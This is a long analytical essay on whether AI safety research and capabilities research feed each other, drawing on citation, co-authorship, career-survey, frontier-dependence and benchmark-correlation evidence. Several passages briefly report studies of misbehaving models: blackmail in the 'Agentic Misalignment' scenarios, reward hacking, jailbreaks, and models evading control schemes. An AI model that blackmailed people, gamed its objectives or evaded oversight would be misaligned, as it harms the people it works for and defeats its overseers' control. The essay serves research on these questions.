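The closest large measurement is now partly out of date. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested a common complaint that research into how language models work has little effect on how people build them. They started with 9,248 papers from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, two leading NLP conferences. Adding the papers that these cited and the papers that cited them produced a network of 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations.

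Mosbach and colleagues use a broad category, interpretability and analysis, which covers any paper that aims at a deeper understanding of how NLP systems behave or work internally. They identified 477 such papers from the tracks into which conferences sort submissions. For papers published elsewhere, they trained a classifier on titles and abstracts.

The classifier was right about 87.8% of the 556 hand-checked papers. A classifier that never used the interpretability label would have done slightly better, because about 91% of those papers were not interpretability papers. Every paper that the actual classifier labelled as interpretability belonged there (100% precision), but it found only 42% of the interpretability papers (its recall). It recognised 78.1% of a separate set of 105 interpretability papers that survey respondents had suggested.

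Mosbach and colleagues describe their results as conservative because their classifier finds too few interpretability papers. But the same error inflates one of their main findings, that most citations of interpretability papers come from outside the subfield, because any citing interpretability paper the classifier misses is counted as outside it. The finding held when they repeated the count using only conference papers with official track labels. Of the 2,283 citations to interpretability papers in that count, 1,437 (63%) came from other tracks.

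Although 63% of citations to interpretability work came from outside the subfield, the subfield was also quite inward-looking for its size. Interpretability papers made up roughly 5% to 7% of the conference papers, depending on whether papers without a listed track are included, yet they supplied the other 37% of the citations. If papers in all tracks have similar numbers of references, interpretability researchers cited their own subfield five to seven times as often as expected from its size, and everyone else cited it about two thirds as often as expected.

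The averages also hide large differences among the citing tracks. In the track on large language models, probably the nearest of these to frontier capabilities research, 11.2% of references within the collection were to interpretability papers. In the track on sentiment analysis (detecting opinions in text), the figure was 1.3%. Interpretability findings were evidently reaching researchers who worked on large models.

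Mosbach and colleagues compared papers of the same age by calculating the chance that a random interpretability paper had more citations than a random paper from another track in the same year. In 2023, the chance was 57.1% against machine translation, and only the ethics and large language model tracks did better than interpretability. This method also keeps a few famous papers from dominating the result, as they would in an average.

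#### Influence on new methods

Citation counts alone would not answer the complaint, since an author can cite a finding without using it. The most cited interpretability papers received most of their citations as background. The most cited papers outside interpretability received citations mainly for their methods, which is unsurprising because many introduced popular models and datasets.

Mosbach and colleagues read the titles and abstracts of 456 papers outside interpretability that Semantic Scholar had marked as highly influenced by one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. Over a third proposed new methods. Many of these concerned in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and drew on earlier analysis of what those examples contribute. Others proposed methods for reducing social bias and relied on datasets for measuring stereotypes.

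This is good evidence that attempts to understand models lead to new techniques. It is unclear how often this happens, because the sample began with the ten most cited papers and is weak evidence about the typical one. Only some of these methods would count as a flow from safety research to capabilities. Of the two examples, better in-context learning makes a model more useful, but less bias is a safety gain under most definitions.

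Mosbach and colleagues also looked at the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability and found that 28 were not highly influenced by any interpretability paper. They conclude that the most influential work acknowledges interpretability findings but probably isn't driven by them. The other 22 were highly influenced by at least one interpretability paper. That seems like a lot for a small subfield, but it is hard to judge without the same count for machine translation or summarisation.

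#### The survey

Between March and June 2024, Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Respondents mostly agreed that NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without interpretability research, but not that the progress would have been impossible. Citation counts cannot show what would have happened without that research, though the survey answers are only opinions.

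Of the 138 respondents, 133 considered interpretability research important. Among those who worked on other subjects, 60% said it gave them research ideas and 65% said it changed how they thought about what models can and cannot do. About 31% of respondents called it unimportant for engineering large language models, the highest figure among the five areas in the survey. Interpretability researchers rated its effect on progress lower than others did, perhaps because they had read more of the ordinary papers and not only the famous ones.

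The researchers recruited participants through mailing lists, social media and their own contacts, so people with some interest in the subject were probably more likely to reply. PhD students made up 41% of respondents, and only one was an industry practitioner who did not do research. The survey is therefore weak evidence about what happens inside companies that build frontier models.

The study as a whole is also limited as evidence about alignment. Its category includes a good deal of work on linguistics and on the weaknesses of particular models, which has little to do with making systems pursue their developers' intentions. Its starting set leaves out the main machine learning conferences, the Alignment Forum and company blogs, where much safety-minded interpretability work appears. It also measures only what other researchers took from interpretability, not how much interpretability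 research relied on advances in capabilities.

#### A later reading

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) interpret the same evidence more cautiously in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. Two of them, Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva, also worked on the 2024 study. They write that the influence of interpretability papers is mainly conceptual and that most citations do not credit these papers with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. Their position paper has no new citation count, so it differs from the 2024 study largely in emphasis.

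It does describe cases in which interpretability findings led to practical results. Researchers who viewed certain layers of a language model as a store of keys and values later developed ways to edit what the model has learned without retraining it. In robotics, the influence functions described earlier helped researchers find harmful demonstrations, and they achieved the best results at the time with only 33% of the original training data. That is a clear capabilities gain from a method that alignment researchers also use.

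Orgad and colleagues say such successes are a relatively small fraction of the literature. At a 2025 workshop on the subject, where one would expect practical work, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who criticised them as not actionable enough. If most of the practical effect comes from a few papers, citation shares are a weak measure of it, because the share could stay almost the same while the effect doubled or disappeared.

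### Average citation rates of safety papers

Citation counts also give evidence of how much attention safety research receives overall. According to ETO, with data through 2023, AI safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles overall. ETO does not mention correcting for the shorter time newer papers have had to collect citations. Safety research has grown rapidly, which suggests that its articles are newer on average. If so, a correction would widen the gap.

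The average counts citations from other safety researchers together with citations from everyone else, so it does not prove that capabilities researchers rely on safety work. In the invented example, alignment papers receive about 31 citations on average, roughly half of them from other alignment papers. The comparison group also includes many articles that apply AI to other subjects, which may receive fewer citations than work on AI methods.

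*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) gives some idea of who uses safety research. It examined papers on the safety of large language models, including work on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and hallucination. These papers influenced more than four scientific fields on average. But the fields are whole disciplines, such as medicine, so alignment and capabilities research would both fall under computer science.

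Publicity also affects citation counts. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied more than 8,000 papers and found that those shared by AI influencers on social media gained significantly more citations than similar papers that were not. Safety attracts wide public interest, so some of its citation lead could come from exposure. HKU's *Visibility Is Not Disruption* reports that, across AI research as a whole, papers with industry involvement were more likely to be highly cited, while purely academic papers were more likely to show citation patterns associated with a change in research direction. Since companies do much of the best-known safety work, high citation counts may overstate how far that work has redirected other research.

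### What citations miss

The largest gap in ETO's data is probably unpublished work inside companies, which any count of published papers must leave out. The flows may be strongest inside these companies, and outsiders have no good way to tell which direction most of the missing citations would run.

Counting only papers misses alignment research posted on forums. Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical alignment research tended to appear on the Alignment Forum, while applied research tended to appear as preprints. Transformer reports in *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that the time it takes to write papers is one reason safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon skip formal publication. A count of papers alone therefore gives too much weight to applied work. Applied researchers train and test real models and probably cite capabilities research more often than theorists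 do, so the count is likely to overstate how much alignment research as a whole draws on capabilities research.

The forum gap also affects the other direction. A capabilities researcher who picks up an idea from a post may cite a later preprint instead, because it looks more respectable to reviewers, or may cite nothing. If the preprint came from a capabilities group, the idea would be counted as capabilities research even though it came from alignment.

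Some knowledge is so familiar that researchers use it without citing it. Mosbach and colleagues and Muntakim and colleagues both trained with Adam, a standard algorithm for adjusting a network's parameters, and mentioned it without a reference. Most such tools came from research meant to make machine learning work better, so the missing citations make alignment research look less dependent on capabilities research than it is.

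Indirect borrowing has a similar effect. Wahle and colleagues suggest that NLP authors may cite an NLP paper that drew on outside work and feel no need to cite the original. An alignment researcher who learns a technique from an earlier alignment paper may likewise cite only that paper, even though the technique came from another field. An analyst could trace the earlier paper's references back, but would soon reach almost all of machine learning.

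Courtesy citations inflate the apparent flow. Authors add them to show that they know a subject, to place their work in a debate or to satisfy a reviewer. A capabilities paper might cite an alignment paper in its opening paragraph and use nothing from it. Courtesy citations probably go to well-known papers more than to obscure ones. Counting only citations automatically labelled influential removes many of them, if the labels are right.

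Even with these corrections, a citation share would not measure capability dependence. Ethan Perez and colleagues, for example, had language models write their 154 sets of test questions, which would have been impossible without a capable model. Such a paper may include only one reference for the model it relies on and dozens for background, and the matrix counts them all equally. Finding out what alignment researchers would have done without a particular advance takes a different kind of evidence, such as a comparison with closely matched papers or a sudden change in funding.

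## Co-authorship and the movement of researchers between the fields

Co-authorship is evidence of closer contact than citation is. Two people who write a paper together have usually discussed it, shared code and corrected each other's mistakes, so they can pass on practical knowledge that citations don't show. Researchers who change fields take such knowledge with them. There is little published evidence on co-authorship or movement between alignment and capabilities research, and most of it comes from studies designed to answer other questions.

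### What a shared paper can reveal

In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, the physicist Newman built networks from papers in physics, biomedicine and computer science by linking any two people who had written a paper together. He thought most co-authors knew each other, except in very large collaborations. A paper with 1,000 authors creates 499,500 pairs, and many of those people may never have met. The same problem arises with AI companies' reports on new models, which can list hundreds of staff from both safety and capabilities teams.

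A co-authorship link also doesn't show which way knowledge moved. When an alignment researcher and a capabilities researcher publish together, either may have brought the idea and the other the training code, and the link looks the same in both cases. A citation at least shows whose work came first and who used it.

### Measures and null models

Homophily is the fraction of collaborations that are between people in the same field. It counts only direct links, so analysts add measures of indirect connection. The shortest path between two people is the chain of co-authorships that connects them in the fewest steps. If Ada has written with Ben, and Ben with Carla, but Ada has never written with Carla, the shortest path from Ada to Carla has two steps and runs through Ben. A person's betweenness is the number of shortest paths between other people that run through that person. Someone with high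 betweenness is well placed to carry knowledge from one group to another, though the measure cannot show that they did.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. A null model provides that baseline by randomising one feature of the network and keeping the rest. One common model keeps every link in place and shuffles the field labels at random among the authors. If homophily is much higher in the real network than in the shuffled ones, field is related to who works with whom. Another model keeps each person's number of collaborators but picks new collaborators at random. This tests whether a pattern arises simply because some people have far more collaborators than others.

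Rewiring is a fairly easy test to pass, because each paper links all its authors to one another, creating tight clusters that rewiring breaks up. Newman found that papers with three or more authors accounted for only about half of the clustering in his networks. The rest needed a social explanation, such as people working at the same institution.

### Safety and ethics as a test of the method

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) is the largest relevant study. It compares safety research with research on AI ethics, which covers matters such as bias, fairness and accountability. It has no category for capabilities research, so it is useful here mainly for its method. Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences from 2020 to 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 216 keywords, then had a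 language model discard those that were not mainly about safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Removing authors with only one paper in the collection gave a network of 4,564 people.

Homophily in this network was 83.1%. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent share for ethics researchers was 68.2%. These values were far above those in both null models.

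Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as covering people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but their definitions rule this out. A "pure" safety author has no ethics keywords in any paper and a "pure" ethics author has no safety keywords, so the two could never have written a paper together, and homophily would be 100%. The three percentages are exactly consistent if the calculation sorted everyone into just two groups. It probably assigned the 51% of authors in the network who had worked on both subjects to whichever field they were closer to. If so, many of the people counted in one field had also published in the other.

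Another problem is that an author's label comes from the keywords in that author's papers, including the papers that create the co-authorship links. Two people who write a safety paper together each become more likely to count as safety researchers, so some homophily would appear even if people chose their collaborators without regard to field. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this, because it also breaks the connection between a shared paper and its authors' labels. Labelling the two people in each pair using only papers they did not write together would solve the problem.

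#### How much depends on a few people

According to the study's abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections between safety and ethics, but the figures in the underlying table are for authors, not papers. The 5% of authors with the most collaborators, about 230 people, lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the two groups.

The observed figure of 88.1% is only slightly higher than the 86.4% found with shuffled labels, though the difference is statistically significant. With rewired links, the figure was 77.0%. A few well-connected people would therefore carry most of the paths between almost any two groups in this network, so the 88.1% is little evidence that the connection between these two fields is especially fragile. Newman found something similar in physics, where on average 64% of a scientist's shortest paths to everyone else ran through a single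 collaborator.

Roytburg and Miller also found that removing the best-connected authors reduced connections between the groups. In their table, removing 200 authors lowered the share of paths running through the top 5% by 37 percentage points in the real network, compared with 39 points in the null model with shuffled labels and 59 points in the one with rewired links. This contradicts their text, which describes a faster decline in the real network than in the null models.

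Their measure of reach is better evidence of separation, although the effect is modest. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled. The share was 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. By seven steps, the difference between within-group and cross-group pairs was no longer statistically significant.

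### Why the 83% figure cannot be carried over

Homophily depends heavily on the relative size of the groups. Suppose 90% of authors work on capabilities and 10% on alignment, and they choose collaborators at random. The chance that both people in a collaboration work on capabilities is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the chance that both work on alignment is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. So 82% of links would join people in the same field even though nobody preferred their own field.

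Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, proposed a coefficient that corrects for this:

r = (observed same-group share − share expected by chance) ÷ (1 − share expected by chance)

The assortativity coefficient, r, is 0 when people mix at random and 1 when the groups never mix. In the safety–ethics network, the published percentages imply that safety researchers account for 55% of the places in collaborations and ethics researchers for 45%. With random mixing, about 51% of links would be within the same group, and comparing the observed share with that figure gives an r of 0.66. For comparison, Newman calculated 0.59 for American college football teams, which mostly play opponents in their own regional conference.

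The table shows what a homophily of 83.1% would mean for groups of different sizes.

| Smaller group's share of places in collaborations | Lowest possible homophily | Homophily expected by chance | r if homophily is 83.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (safety and ethics) | 11% | 51% | 0.66 |
| 10% | 80% | 82% | 0.06 |
| 5% | 90% | 90.5% | Impossible |

The lowest possible homophily rises when one group is small, because a small group can take part in only so many collaborations. If alignment researchers hold 10% of the places, at most 20% of links can cross between the fields. A homophily of 83.1% would then mean that about 92% of collaborations involving an alignment researcher also included a capabilities researcher. The two fields would be working together almost as if there were no boundary between them, even though the same homophily suggests a deep divide between safety and ethics.

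### A network of 200 safety papers

In 2026, a group of social science PhD students published a draft map of safety research. It covers 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. More than 95% of the authors belong to a single connected network. That is high but not extraordinary, since the largest connected group held 80% to 90% of authors in most of the databases Newman studied.

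The students weight each link so that papers with long author lists do not dominate. In the 2026 network, a paper with n authors adds 1/√(n − 1) to the link between each pair. The students credit this formula to Newman, but his adds 1/(n − 1). Under Newman's formula, two people who have written three papers together, with two, three and four authors, have a link weight of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3, or about 1.8.

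The change matters mainly for papers with many authors. Under Newman's formula, every paper adds 1 to an author's total, as if the author had divided their time equally among their co-authors. With the square root, a paper with 101 authors adds 10. Any measure that uses these weights will therefore favour people on papers with very many authors, many of which come from companies.

#### People with several affiliations

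The students found that people who had listed more than one institution across their papers made up less than 10% of authors but more than 60% of those above the 75th percentile for betweenness. Most multi-institution authors had moved between universities and companies or non-profits in mid-career, rather than leaving for a job after their doctorate. If such people hold the network together, job moves could be one of the main ways knowledge travels between institutions.

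The two percentages can both be true only if fewer than a sixth of authors are above the 75th percentile, rather than the expected quarter. This is possible because many authors are tied at zero. Someone with a single paper has zero betweenness, because all of that person's co-authors are linked to one another, and also has little chance to show a change of employer. Writing more papers therefore raises both betweenness and the chance of having several affiliations, which would produce some of the pattern even if moving jobs had no effect. Comparing authors with the same number of papers would show how much of the pattern remains.

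#### Frontier companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind are the three institutions with the most papers in the collection, but they rank well below the leading universities for centrality. An institution is central if it has many links to others that are themselves well connected. The students conclude that the companies are relatively insular. But links between institutions don't show what happens inside them, such as daily contact between a company's safety and capabilities teams.

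Universities may also look more central on a co-authorship map than they are. Safety fellowships often pair junior researchers with mentors from companies, and the fellows may list their university as their affiliation. The map would then show their work as a university collaboration, even though the fellowship arranged it.

#### Objections to the collection

The students chose the papers by hand, aiming to capture what practitioners regard as the canon. They started with landmark papers, added others from social media, forums and searches for prominent researchers, then checked the result against four expert reading lists. Readers replied that 200 papers was far too few. One pointed out that a single fellowship programme had contributed to about 185 papers, and estimated that including similar programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500.

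Choosing famous papers probably affects the shape of the network as well as its size. Well-known researchers tend to write well-known papers, often with one another, so a network built from famous papers is likely to look more connected than the whole field. The students agreed that they should repeat the analysis on a larger collection. They have not yet mapped capabilities research, which they are considering as a comparison, so the network cannot show how often safety researchers work with capabilities researchers.

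### Careers that cross between the fields

Surveys of fellowship alumni are the most direct evidence on moves from safety to capabilities. MATS, a research fellowship that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with mentors, acknowledged in 2023 the criticism that programmes like it may train people who end up advancing capabilities. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes and received 72 replies, a response rate of 46%. Of the respondents, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control, 29% did alignment research independently, and one person (1.4%) worked on capabilities.

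MATS's figure for the share of alumni working on capabilities is too uncertain to be conclusive. About 85 alumni did not reply, and people who had left the field had less reason to. If one in ten of the non-respondents worked on capabilities, the true share would be about 6%. MATS first published a figure of 7%, then corrected it after finding that it included people outside the survey's scope. Adding two eligible alumni who answered late would make the corrected figure 4.1%. Some safety staff at large AI companies, where the distinction between alignment and capabilities matters most, ticked both categories.

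Other estimates are higher. Someone who helps run the programme later put the ratio at eight alumni in safety roles for each one in capabilities, compared with 35 to 1 among employed alumni in the 2024 survey. A review of 647 profiles from nine fellowships estimated that about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at frontier companies outside teams explicitly devoted to safety. The reviewer worked quickly and judged many cases by eye. Some of those 30 may work on policy or security, and several of the fellowships train people for policy or journalism, so the share among technical researchers could be higher or lower than 4.5%.

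A newer MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, is less helpful. In its breakdown of 106 alumni by cohort, about 95% count as being at an AI safety organisation and 81% at a frontier company, so most must be in both groups. The survey does not separate safety jobs at those companies from capabilities jobs, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer.

Judging a programme's effect also requires knowing what alumni would have done without it, not just where they work now. When MATS asked participants in its winter 2023–24 programme what they might otherwise have done, 21% named a job at a technology company unrelated to alignment, and 24% named independent alignment research without a mentor. Some of the first group might have ended up in capabilities research anyway. A programme could therefore lead a few people into capabilities research while drawing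 more people away from it.

Counting people also gives every move equal weight. Some members of the safety community think earlier efforts to interest people in the risks of AI helped lead to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. On that view, a handful of founders sped up capabilities more than any number of junior hires could. Others reply that anyone who blames those efforts for the companies must also credit them with the wider movement to reduce the risks. Alumni surveys cannot resolve this disagreement, because they record what former fellows do now, not what led other people to found companies.

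All these surveys start with people who trained in safety, so they miss most moves from capabilities research into safety. Anthropic's founders, who had worked on scaling laws and GPT-3, would not appear in any of them.

### What a proper comparison would need

A study of alignment and capabilities could reuse most of Roytburg and Miller's method. It would need to keep people who work in both fields as a separate group, since they are the most likely to carry knowledge between them and a two-way split hides them. It should report r alongside homophily. As with citations, it should also calculate the same figures for other pairs of fields, such as computer vision and language processing, to show how much separation is normal. Requiring two papers in a field before counting someone as active there would limit the effect of labelling errors.

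Co-authorship does not show which way knowledge moved between the fields, but publication dates could provide some of that information. An analyst could identify researchers who published on capabilities before their first alignment paper, then check whether their new co-authors began using methods from that earlier work. Repeating this for researchers who moved from alignment to capabilities would allow a comparison of the two flows. The analyst would also need a control group of similar researchers who gained no such co-author, because popular methods spread whether or not anyone changes fields.

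A study of career moves would have to sample researchers from both fields and follow them through employment records, so that the result did not depend on who answered a survey. The hardest part would be classifying jobs inside frontier companies, where the same person may train a model and test its safety. Job titles will not separate the two kinds of work, so the companies would have to report how their researchers divide their time.

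## Whether safety progress needs more capable models

A capable model can appear in a safety paper for three reasons. The researchers may have used it because it was available, when an older model would have worked just as well. They may have needed it because weaker models do not show the behaviour being studied or cannot carry out the method. Or they may report a better safety score that comes from the model's general improvement rather than from a new safety idea.

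Safety work is capability-dependent only if it needed a more capable model. When an AI company reports that its best safety work came from its most capable models, this shows that the company used those models, but not whether a weaker model would have been enough.

### Scoring safety papers for dependence

In the second half of 2026, a researcher tried to measure capability dependence in published work. The dataset contains 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025, drawn from three yearly reviews of technical AI safety. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, received each item's text and date, the models it used, and information about the most capable model at the time. It then rated how much the item's central result depended on frontier models, from 1 to 4. It did not rate 44 items because they had too little evidence, which left 477.

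| Score | What the central result needed | Contributions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI model | 59 | 12.4% |
| 2 | Only models below the frontier | 248 | 52.0% |
| 3 | Only models below the frontier, though stronger ones materially improved the work | 157 | 32.9% |
| 4 | A frontier model | 13 | 2.7% |

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (2022) scored 1. Reward hacking means doing well on a stated objective in a way the designers did not want. The paper studies it with definitions, proofs and small worked examples. The latent adversarial training paper by Casper and colleagues scored 2. They showed their method worked on an image classifier, a small text model and Llama-2-7B-chat, all well below the frontier in 2024.

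"Agentic Misalignment" (2025) scored 3. It put models to work in fictional companies where they had an opportunity to blackmail someone. Tests on leading models such as Claude Opus 4 made the findings relevant to the systems people were using. But DeepSeek-R1, a weaker model, used blackmail in 79% of trials of the main scenario, so observing the behaviour did not require a frontier model.

"Deliberative Alignment" (2024) scored 4. OpenAI researchers trained o1, then one of the most capable models, to reason about written safety rules before answering. No weaker model in the study produced the central result.

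### How often results needed the frontier

Of the contributions, 64.4% scored 1 or 2, so they neither needed frontier models nor gained much from them. But of the 330 papers with usable information about their models, about 74% used at least one closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private. Many closed models are cheap or old, so this percentage doesn't measure frontier use, but it shows that a list of the models in a paper would be a misleading measure of how much the work depended on frontier models.

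The most cited papers depended more on model capability. Of the 96 scored papers in the top quarter by citations per year, 7.3% scored 4, meaning they needed a frontier model, and 47.9% scored 3. Among the other 381 contributions, 1.6% scored 4. Only seven papers make up the 7.3%, but they are more than half of the 13 that scored 4.

Frontier models may make more important results possible. Papers about the newest models may also attract more attention whatever their quality, and the companies that build those models are good at publicising their research. Papers with at least one author from a frontier company made up 36.3% of those with known affiliations but 52.0% of the highly cited ones. The data cannot separate these explanations. Even among the highly cited papers, 44.8% scored 1 or 2.

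Among safety papers from frontier companies, 6.1% needed a frontier model, compared with 1.1% of papers from elsewhere. Although these companies have the best access to frontier models, 47.3% of their papers scored 1 or 2, meaning they made little use of that access.

#### Differences between subfields

Scores differ more between subfields than between any other groups in the dataset. All 43 contributions on theory and agent foundations scored 1 or 2, averaging 1.10. In interpretability, the second-largest subfield, 86.5% of the 104 papers scored 1 or 2. Researchers can use a small open model to study how a neural network represents a fact, and small models are often easier to analyze.

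Evaluations and benchmarks was the only subfield with a median score of 3, and 62.5% of its papers had that score. Researchers have to test the newest models to learn what those models do, although the same behaviour often appears in older ones. Control and monitoring had the largest share of papers that needed a frontier model, at 8.9%. A scheme for supervising a possibly hostile model is hard to test on a model too weak to evade it.

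The figure for the whole field therefore varies with its mix of subjects. If half of the interpretability researchers moved to evaluations, average dependence on more capable models would rise even though no subject had become more dependent. A general claim that "safety research" does or does not depend on more capable models is likely to be wrong about at least one large subfield.

#### The trend since 2023

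From 2019 to 2022, 88.0% of the contributions scored 1 or 2. In 2023 the share fell to 61.3%, and it has stayed between 61% and 65% since. It probably fell because instruction-following chat models became widely available, which gave researchers something new to study and a new tool to study it with. Part of the drop may also come from how the dataset was built, because the reviews began in 2023 and would include earlier papers only if they still seemed worth listing.

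The share of safety papers that needed a frontier model fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% in 2025. Because the counts are small, a handful of papers in 2023 and five out of 268 in 2025, this is weak evidence of a decline but better evidence against a steep rise. Models improved enormously over those years, so the share should have risen if safety research had to follow the frontier closely.

### How far to trust the scores

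The author checked ten papers by hand and agreed with the language model on five. The other five were disagreements between a 2 and a 3, and the language model gave the higher score in four. It tended to give a 3 whenever a stronger model brought a measurable gain, such as a larger model grading answers more like a person would. The author applied a stricter rule, so the 32.9% is probably too high.

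None of the ten papers scored 4 by either method, so the check provides no information about the category that matters most to the debate. If the model missed frontier dependence in one in twenty of the other 464 contributions, the true number of frontier-dependent contributions would be about 36, or 7.6%, which is nearly three times the published figure but still small.

The model also scored a random 100 papers under three versions of the instructions. It gave no paper a 4 under the standard version or under a version with a stricter standard for finding dependence. Under a version with a looser standard, it gave five papers a 4. The share of papers scored as needing a frontier model therefore depends on the wording, but it was small under all three versions.

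Scores of 4 may be rare partly because of the scoring rule. A paper earns a 4 only if it contains evidence that a frontier model was necessary, and most researchers have no reason to repeat an experiment on weaker models they expect to fail. The rule can also score a paper too high. "Deliberative Alignment" earned its 4 partly because it reports no weaker model that worked, which does not prove that none would have.

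A more serious problem is that the dataset cannot include unpublished work inside frontier companies, where dependence is probably highest. It also leaves out projects that researchers never started because they lacked the means. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page states that useful safety research often requires cutting-edge models and that many researchers outside industry cannot pursue it because of the cost. The centre offers them free use of a cluster of 80 graphics processors. If the centre is right, a low share of frontier-dependent papers partly reflects what researchers could afford. The scores cover only research that was done, so they cannot rule out that better access would have led to different and more valuable work.

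### Yesterday's frontier

A score of 2 means that models below the frontier of the time were sufficient. Those models still came from capabilities research, often recent research. Llama-2-7B-chat came out in July 2023, less than a year before the latent adversarial training paper. DeepSeek-R1 was a few months old when Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", and it would have been the best model in the world two years earlier.

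Only the 59 contributions that scored 1 needed no AI model. The other 418, or 87.6%, needed a trained model, though sometimes a small one or one several years old. This suggests that most safety research needs some earlier capabilities progress, but little of it needs the latest.

If safety researchers had always worked with models a year behind the best, they could probably have obtained most of these results, some of them later. But there would have been no ChatGPT, no Llama models and very little of the work on how chat models behave if capabilities research had stopped at the end of 2021. The scores are good evidence about the effect of a one-year lag but almost no evidence about the effect of a halt, because the rubric's reference point moves forward whenever a better model appears.

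The step in 2023 followed by a plateau suggests a threshold. Once models could hold a conversation and follow instructions, researchers could do many kinds of safety work that had been impossible before, and further gains in capability made fewer new kinds possible. There may be other thresholds ahead. For example, researchers can do only preliminary work on models that can hide their intentions from a skilled investigator until such models exist.

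A more informative measure would be the lag between the release of the earliest model that could have supported each result and the result's publication. Short lags throughout a subfield would mean that it follows the frontier closely, while a lag of four years would mean that something other than model capabilities had limited its researchers, such as ideas, time or staff. Anyone can rerun an experiment on older open models, but companies withdraw old closed models, so this kind of study gets harder the longer researchers wait.

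### Safety scores that rise with capability

A model can score better on a safety test without anyone having done safety research. Ren and colleagues measured how common this was in 2024 by comparing model rankings, the same method that showed that preference benchmarks are poor at separating alignment from capability.

They calculated the capabilities score described earlier by principal component analysis, after rescaling each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1 so that one with widely spread results would not dominate:

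capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is the model's rescaled result on the first benchmark and w₁ is that benchmark's weight. Scores for the listed models range from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for the much larger Mixtral 8x22B.

The 78.7% correlation between capability and MT-Bench across 26 models means that a model's rank on one typically differs from its rank on the other by about five places. If the rankings were unrelated, the typical difference would be about eleven.

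The table gives a selection of the results. A positive figure means that more capable models looked safer.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of long passages, used in scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Resistance to older kinds of misleading text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| Quality of conversation | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
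| Graduate-level science, used in scalable oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Match between confidence and accuracy | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Ethical conduct in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability. This tended to be true of benchmarks that test what a model knows about ethics, but not of those that test how it behaves. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring the correlations, since plausible arguments had often predicted them badly.

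The WMDP correlation of −87.5% is negative because a model gets a lower safety score for answering more questions correctly. The benchmark is a knowledge test with the scoring reversed, and its results track capability very closely. The jailbreak results are weaker evidence than they appear, because 26 unrelated models would produce a correlation beyond about ±39% by chance one time in twenty. Models from the same developer resemble one another, so the real margin is wider.

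#### How one score mixes safety and capability

The Brier score described earlier shows how capability can improve a safety measure. It averages squared errors, so lower is better, and for yes-or-no outcomes it splits into two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + average of p(1 − p)

In the second part, p is how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. Suppose one model is 60% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time, while another is 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their calibration error is zero. The first model's Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, and the second's is 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09. The second model's score is lower, and so better, only because it gets more answers right.

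Without the second part, the score measures only calibration, and its correlation with accuracy falls from 95.5% to 20.1%. Ren and colleagues recommend designing safety benchmarks so that the score itself excludes capability. Researchers could instead agree to compare methods only on the same model, but Ren and colleagues found that such norms tend to lapse once a benchmark becomes popular.

### Later tests with newer models

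Newer studies support the general warning but also complicate it. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, with reasoning tests and knowledge tests often agreeing as closely as tests of the same concept.

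If safety benchmarks disagree this much, the correlation between "safety" and capability depends on which benchmarks an analyst chooses. For example, BBQ, a test of social bias, has one half in which the text does not contain the answer, so an unbiased model should decline to guess, and another in which it does. Ren and colleagues found a correlation with capability of −37.3% for the first half and 76.8% for the second. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy tracks reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracks other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

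In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied tests of agents, which are models that act through tools as well as answering questions. They used up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 and measured capability by scores on two knowledge tests. On R-Judge, which asks a model whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe, the correlation with capability depended on the scoring method. The correlation with one of the knowledge tests was 0.71 for accuracy averaged over safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 for the share of safe records that a model recognised as safe.

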